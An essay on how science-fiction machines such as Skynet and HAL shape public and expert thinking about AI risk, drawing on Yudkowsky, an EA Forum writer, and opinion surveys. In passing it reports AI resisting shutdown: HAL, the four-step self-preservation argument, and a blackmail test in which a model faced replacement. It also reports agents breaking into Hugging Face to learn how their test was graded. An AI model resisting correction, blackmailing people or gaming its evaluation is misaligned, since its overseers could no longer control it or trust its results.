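In *The Terminator* (1984), an American defence network called Skynet starts a nuclear war. A soldier from the future explains that it saw "all people as a threat", whichever side they were on. In the 1991 sequel, Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August 1997, and fights back when its operators panic and try to switch it off.

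| Machine | Why it kills | What the story makes easy to assume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The robots of *R.U.R.* | Revolt against their masters | Machines that become more like people will resent serving them |
| HAL 9000 | Conflicting orders, then the threat of disconnection | A dangerous computer is a single mind that works perfectly until it turns |
| Colossus | Enforcing its order to prevent war | One machine can take control of everything at once |
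| AM | Hatred | A conscious machine will be malicious |
| Skynet | Self-defence | Machines wake up suddenly, and open war follows |

Only AM kills mainly out of hatred, so it isn't fair to say that science fiction has simply taught people to expect malice. The stories are more alike in how the danger arises. In every one except Čapek's, the enemy is a single computer, or several that merge into one, and it very quickly stops being a tool.

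### Why a story isn't evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher, thinks that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, but in a 2007 essay he asked people to keep films out of the discussion. He calls it a fallacy to generalise from fictional evidence, meaning to treat events in a story as if they showed what is likely in the real world.

Yudkowsky's first objection is that an author has to choose specific details, while a forecaster can say that something has a 30% chance of happening or admit to not knowing. He illustrates this with a parody of a story in which an astronaut's weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less probable. If a plot has 20 independent details, each with an even chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about one in a million.

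He measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds of a claim. He supposes that a scenario as specific as *The Matrix*, a 1999 film in which machines keep people in capsules, needs about 100 bits to become as likely as not. With 98 bits, the odds would be 1 to 4, and five more would raise them to 8 to 1. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to pick this future out from countless others as worth considering. Anyone who opens a discussion by asking whether AI will put us in capsules has skipped that step, because the idea came from a screenwriter and not from evidence.

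Authors also choose their details for drama, and a film needs a fight that either side could win. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, although that may be much more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots.

Yudkowsky also thinks that films are too easy to remember. When somebody suggests building a very intelligent machine, people object that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as though the war had happened on another planet. He doesn't claim that they believe the film, and he points out that nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the war in the *Terminator* series. He once made a similar mistake himself. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a reason to doubt that brain implants would make people much cleverer, Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the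 character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending a fictional character's abilities.

Some predictions in science fiction come true. John Brunner described something like a computer worm in a 1975 novel, years before worms became a nuisance. But other writers had space pirates navigate by slide rule, and people mostly remember the successes. Any test of how well science fiction predicts technology would have to count the failures too.

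The likelihood ratio leads to the same conclusion. Audiences enjoy murderous computers whether or not real ones will ever be dangerous, so such films are about equally likely to exist either way, and the ratio is close to 1. A film might still be some evidence if its makers had consulted experts, and Kubrick's advisers included Marvin Minsky. But anyone who has already taken Minsky's overoptimistic forecasts into account would be counting them twice by treating the film as further evidence.

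### The case for the Terminator comparison

skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks that people who worry about AI should stop disowning the Terminator. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members give high priority to risks from AI.) The film and the serious argument share two claims: people may eventually build AI more powerful than themselves, and that AI may not share their goals. Critics of the comparison usually object that real AI wouldn't develop a sudden loathing for humanity. But Skynet doesn't either. It attacks people because they might switch it off, which is much the same reason that Omohundro gives for expecting a chess robot to resist being unplugged.

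In the essay, skluug concedes that the serious worry about AI differs from the films. Nobody expects time travel. People in the films fight the machines on fairly equal terms, while a real superintelligence would presumably win easily, which makes the serious worry worse than the films in this respect. Some researchers also expect a less cinematic disaster. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, has described one in which society comes to depend on AI systems that then fail together. Even in that scenario, skluug points out, the machines may control armies.

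Part of skluug's case is about honesty. If a researcher says the danger is nothing like *The Terminator* and then describes machines exterminating humanity, listeners will wonder what they have misunderstood. skluug also thinks films can help a cause, and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on asteroids. Ord thinks *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, which came out a few years after astronomers watched a comet hit Jupiter, helped win political support for dealing with the threat from asteroids.

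In the asteroid example, films drew public attention to a danger that astronomers already had evidence for, from craters and a recent collision. When skluug wrote, the argument about rogue AI had little evidence of that kind. In the essay, skluug also claims that people write stories about AI turning on humanity because AI might really do so. This is the weakest part of the case, since people also write many stories about things that don't exist, such as vampires.

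Yudkowsky and skluug disagree less than they seem to. Without the cyborg, the time travel, the date in 1997 and the single defence network, the film's plot reduces to the two claims that skluug cares about. Yudkowsky accepts both claims, which are far more probable than the full plot because they specify so little. The two writers still disagree about whether people who start from the film can forget the rest of it.

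### HAL as a test

The example of HAL supports skluug's view at first. In the film, HAL kills people who are about to disconnect it, and tells Bowman that the mission is too important to let him jeopardise it. Its reason for staying switched on is instrumental and involves no hatred, so someone who learned about rogue AI from HAL would have the main idea roughly right.

But HAL has only the motives its writers gave it, and those changed between versions. The film leaves its reasons largely open. In Clarke's novel, HAL is driven by its conflicting orders and by a terror of being disconnected, because it has never slept and doesn't know that anyone can wake up again. His 1982 sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two*, blames the officials who gave the orders. Viewers can argue about which explanation fits the film best, but they can't learn from it why computers would kill people, just as Yudkowsky couldn't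 learn about brain implants from Vinge's character.

What they can take from it is an argument, which goes like this without the spaceship:

1. Operators give a system instructions that conflict in some situations.
2. They also put it in control of something that people need to stay alive.
3. When it behaves oddly, they decide to switch it off.
4. Being switched off would stop it from completing its task, so it has a reason to prevent that.

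The argument does not depend on the film, and engineers can check each of its steps. The first step describes a common situation. Bing Chat, for example, had to answer users' questions while keeping its own rules confidential. The last step is the uncertain one, because a system may have a reason to do something and still not do it.

Anthropic's blackmail test put a model in a position much like HAL's, with a job to do and private messages showing that someone meant to replace it. Kubrick and Clarke decided what HAL would do, but Anthropic had to run the model to find out. Unlike the film, the test is therefore evidence of how an AI model behaves, even though its scenario was leading.

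Other parts of HAL's story are misleading. HAL tells a television interviewer that no computer of its kind has ever made a mistake, and later it murders crew members. Real chatbots have made mistakes since the day of their release, so users have had plenty of warning that they are unreliable. A language model can also run on thousands of machines at once, whereas Bowman disconnects HAL by pulling out memory units in a single room. A viewer could easily conclude from that scene that switching off a dangerous AI takes only courage.

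### How a frightening film can reassure

Science fiction can make a real danger seem unreal, although people usually accuse it of spreading alarm. *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, which reports on focus groups about AI in medicine, quotes a participant who first came across AI in Arnold Schwarzenegger's films and took it for "a fantasy world". That is only one person's remark, but it is easy to see how someone might think AI is as fictional as time travel.

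A film can also lead people to look for the wrong kind of danger. Reynolds (2023) describes how American defence officials use *The Terminator* to talk about military AI. In 2016 Paul Selva, then a senior general, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", and Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States should respond "if our competitors go to Terminators". Meanwhile AI was entering warfare through software that sorts data for people who choose targets. Palantir has said that Ukraine uses its software for this purpose. Such software looks nothing like the film's robots, but its recommendations can lead to deaths.

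The fear raised by the same film can support opposite policies. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots" to make people afraid of building them, while Work feared that China or Russia would build them first.

Some of the specialists quoted in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worry that the familiar stories hide what AI can do now. One, from the arts and humanities, says that vivid accounts of AGI make it very easy to discuss, but that this doesn't show where the greatest risk lies. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents broke into the company, mainly to find out how their test was being marked. Familiar films don't prepare people for this kind of danger, because they lead people to expect a single machine that becomes conscious and declares war.

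### Terminator pictures in the press

The Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, had complained for years about how newspapers illustrated articles on AI. Its page *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* describes articles that show an evil-looking armed robot and warn that machines will become conscious and rise up. According to the page, AI researchers don't worry about this scenario, which combines three misconceptions, about consciousness, evil and robots. A driverless car that hits someone does the same damage whether or not it feels anything. A very capable AI could do harm without malice, as people do when they build a dam that floods an anthill. It wouldn't need a robot body either, since it could work through an internet connection and pay people to do the rest.

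Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures programme, makes the same complaint in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*. She says that when the institute began to talk about AI risk, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it". *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* reports that nine of the ten British researchers interviewed, and four of the eight Canadians, talked about exaggeration in public portrayals of AI. One complained that reporters treat AI as something out of the films.

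The institute does support some fiction about AI. It has run a competition for teams to imagine worlds in which AI turns out well, and has helped sponsor a prize for television scripts about fair uses of AI. Javorsky argues that people need to imagine risks in order to prevent them, and to imagine a good future in order to steer towards it.

People's expectations of a chatbot may also affect how it behaves. Scientific American describes MIT Media Lab research in which users who expected a chatbot to be manipulative set off a hostile exchange, and the chatbot then behaved as they expected. This fits the role-play account of chatbots.

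### What pictures and words do to opinion

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested whether menacing pictures turn people against AI. In March 2020, the researchers gave 1,936 American adults the same short definition of AI. They randomly assigned some to also read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, some that it could end humanity, some both claims and some neither. Separately, they randomly assigned each person to see no picture, two household voice assistants, two friendly robots, or film villains (Skynet's logo with a Terminator, and the robot Ultron from an *Avengers* film). Participants then answered questions about developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, which gave each person a score from 0 (strongly opposed to AI) to 4 (strongly supportive).

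The pictures made no significant difference by themselves. The words made a small one:

| What participants read | Average support for AI |
| --- | --- |
| Hopeful claim | 2.59 |
| Both claims | 2.55 |
| Neither claim | 2.50 |
| Alarming claim | 2.41 |

Only the difference between the hopeful and alarming claims was statistically significant, though the pictures mattered slightly in combination with the words. Support was lowest, at 2.22 on a five-point scale, among people who saw the film villains with the alarming claim, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the voice assistants with the hopeful one. That gap of 0.48 is between the extremes of 16 groups of about 120 people each, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 between the extremes of that many groups of that size.

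Because the researchers assigned the pictures at random, the experiment is good evidence of the effect of one glance at a still image. It doesn't measure what decades of films have done to public opinion. Most of the participants had probably seen many pictures of the Terminator already, so one more may have had no further effect. In an earlier thesis at the same university, Obozintsev also found that the way a text framed AI barely changed people's opinions, although their comments suggested that they got their basic idea of AI from killer robots in films.

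Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, looked for a similar effect on opinions about autonomous weapons and described the results in Good Authority. In a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, calling the weapons "killer robots" didn't make people more opposed to them. The researchers also asked everyone which science-fiction films and series they had seen, half before the questions about weapons and half afterwards. Reminding people of the films first had no overall effect.

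But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened the opposition of the keenest fans. The reminder's effect is better evidence that science fiction causes opposition than the fans' general opposition is, because the researchers controlled the order of the questions but not how many films anyone had watched. Even so, few people in the survey gave science fiction as a reason for their views. Carpenter and Young conclude that most Americans who dislike such weapons object to the weapons themselves.

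### Whether science-fiction fans fear AI more

The University of Delaware announced in August 2020 that 67% of Americans who often watch science fiction wanted more development of AI, compared with 55% of those who don't watch it. If films about HAL and Skynet turned people against AI, frequent viewers should be less likely to want this than people who don't watch science fiction.

Science fiction doesn't necessarily make people like AI, though, since people interested in technology probably watch more of it to begin with. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) used the same survey and took account of age, education, income, politics, religion, reliance on technology and attention to technology news, among other things. Science-fiction viewing then no longer significantly predicted support for AI. It also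 didn't predict how opinions had changed among the 1,205 respondents who answered a second survey about six months later.

Some smaller groups did differ. Among people who regularly followed technology news, keen viewers of science fiction ended up more favourable to AI than non-viewers (2.89 compared with 2.30 on the same scale). Brewer and colleagues suggest that mostly positive news coverage had made the films' villains seem implausible. But keen viewers who often talked about technology with other people ended up less favourable than those who never did (1.77 compared with 2.65). Perhaps people talk more about the villains than about the helpful robots. These patterns, with one other of the same kind, explained less than 1% of the variation in people's later opinions, so we can't conclude much from them about the public as a whole.

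Brewer and colleagues also asked people for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11% mentioned fiction unprompted, and 13% mentioned a danger. Only 35 of the 1,936 named *The Terminator* or Skynet, and ten named HAL or *2001*. People who mentioned fiction were no more opposed to AI than the rest.

Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, surveyed 1,222 Americans in the spring of 2020. Of these, 228 thought that AI can take over the world. People who said that they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely to think so than people who didn't. What mattered more was whether they thought entertainment showed AI realistically. The counts in the paper give these percentages for the two groups:

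| What respondents thought AI can do | Find entertainment realistic (455 people) | Don't find it realistic (175 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| Replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| Carry out surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |

Nader and colleagues report that the link with a takeover is statistically significant. But a gap of five points between groups of this size would arise by chance about one time in five, so their test presumably also included the many people who had no opinion on realism. The links with jobs and surveillance are much clearer. They fit the suspicion that films draw attention away from ordinary harms, although we can't tell from the survey which belief came first. People who already expect killer robots may find films about them more realistic.

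Leaving out the undecided, 83% of people who found entertainment realistic were also optimistic about the future of AI, compared with 64% of those who didn't. Many films have helpful robots too, and when the researchers asked what images of AI came to mind, more people chose helpful robots than killer ones. The researchers only recorded which beliefs occurred together, so the survey can't show that entertainment strongly shapes people's perceptions of AI, although Scientific American cites it as showing this.

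### What people can imagine and what they expect

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, think that science fiction influences what people can picture more than what they believe, so surveys may be measuring the wrong effect. They interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of them studying science or technology. They held half of the interviews in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024 and 2025. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, and asked separately what the student expected to happen.

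Students easily described bad futures, with machine uprisings and dictatorships, and about a third used a film as shorthand. One simply answered "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were vaguer and mostly involved robots that did the washing-up. Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without being asked about it. Eight said it had not influenced them, though seven of those eight had brought it up themselves. One student said *The Terminator* had influenced them, although they had not seen it.

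Few of them expected such films to come true. Only two thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six dismissed it altogether. Most said it exaggerates something real. They generally put the worst futures 100 to 200 years away, if they expected them at all. Vicsek and Pinter worry that people may dismiss a real danger because it resembles a film, or put off thinking about it because what happens in the film seems far in the future.

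The students interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied less on films, because they had used AI themselves, and talked more about jobs and misinformation. Some thought chatbots showed how exaggerated the films were, while others thought chatbots made the films more believable. The study had only 60 students, all from one city, and no comparison group, so it can't measure how common these reactions are or prove that films caused them. It does suggest why experiments with pictures find so little, since a film can give people their only detailed idea of the future without changing how likely they think that future is.

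### Fear of AI and belief that AGI is near

These studies examined whether people support AI, what they think it can do, or what futures they can imagine, but none measured whether fiction makes people think that AGI is near. The Budapest interviews come closest, and in them students placed the futures that looked most like films furthest away.

Fear of AI and belief that AGI is near don't have to go together. The Future of Life Institute's page lists as a myth the idea that people who worry about superhuman AI expect it within a few years. When the institute wrote this, most of the worried people it knew of thought it was decades away. Jensen Huang, by contrast, was plainly pleased to announce that AGI had arrived. A film could therefore make viewers more afraid of AI without changing when they expect AGI, or the reverse.

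Before they had seen a modern chatbot, many Americans already expected very capable machines soon. Nader and colleagues cite a 2019 report by Allan Dafoe and Baobao Zhang in which the public gave a 54% chance that, within ten years, machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. In 2022, AI researchers gave only a 10% chance by 2029, although the definition was stricter. Films may have contributed to the public's higher estimate, but so may news reports or a general expectation that technology will move fast.

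*2001* could plausibly have affected how people interpret ChatGPT. HAL talks fluently, and it also plays chess, reads lips, judges a crew member's drawings and runs a spaceship. In HAL, as in people, conversation accompanies general ability. Someone with HAL in mind might therefore hear a fluent computer and assume that it already had the other abilities or soon would. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a test would be fairly simple. Researchers could show *2001* to one randomly chosen group and a film without computers to another, let everyone talk to a chatbot a week later, then ask how soon AGI will arrive and, separately, how dangerous it will be.
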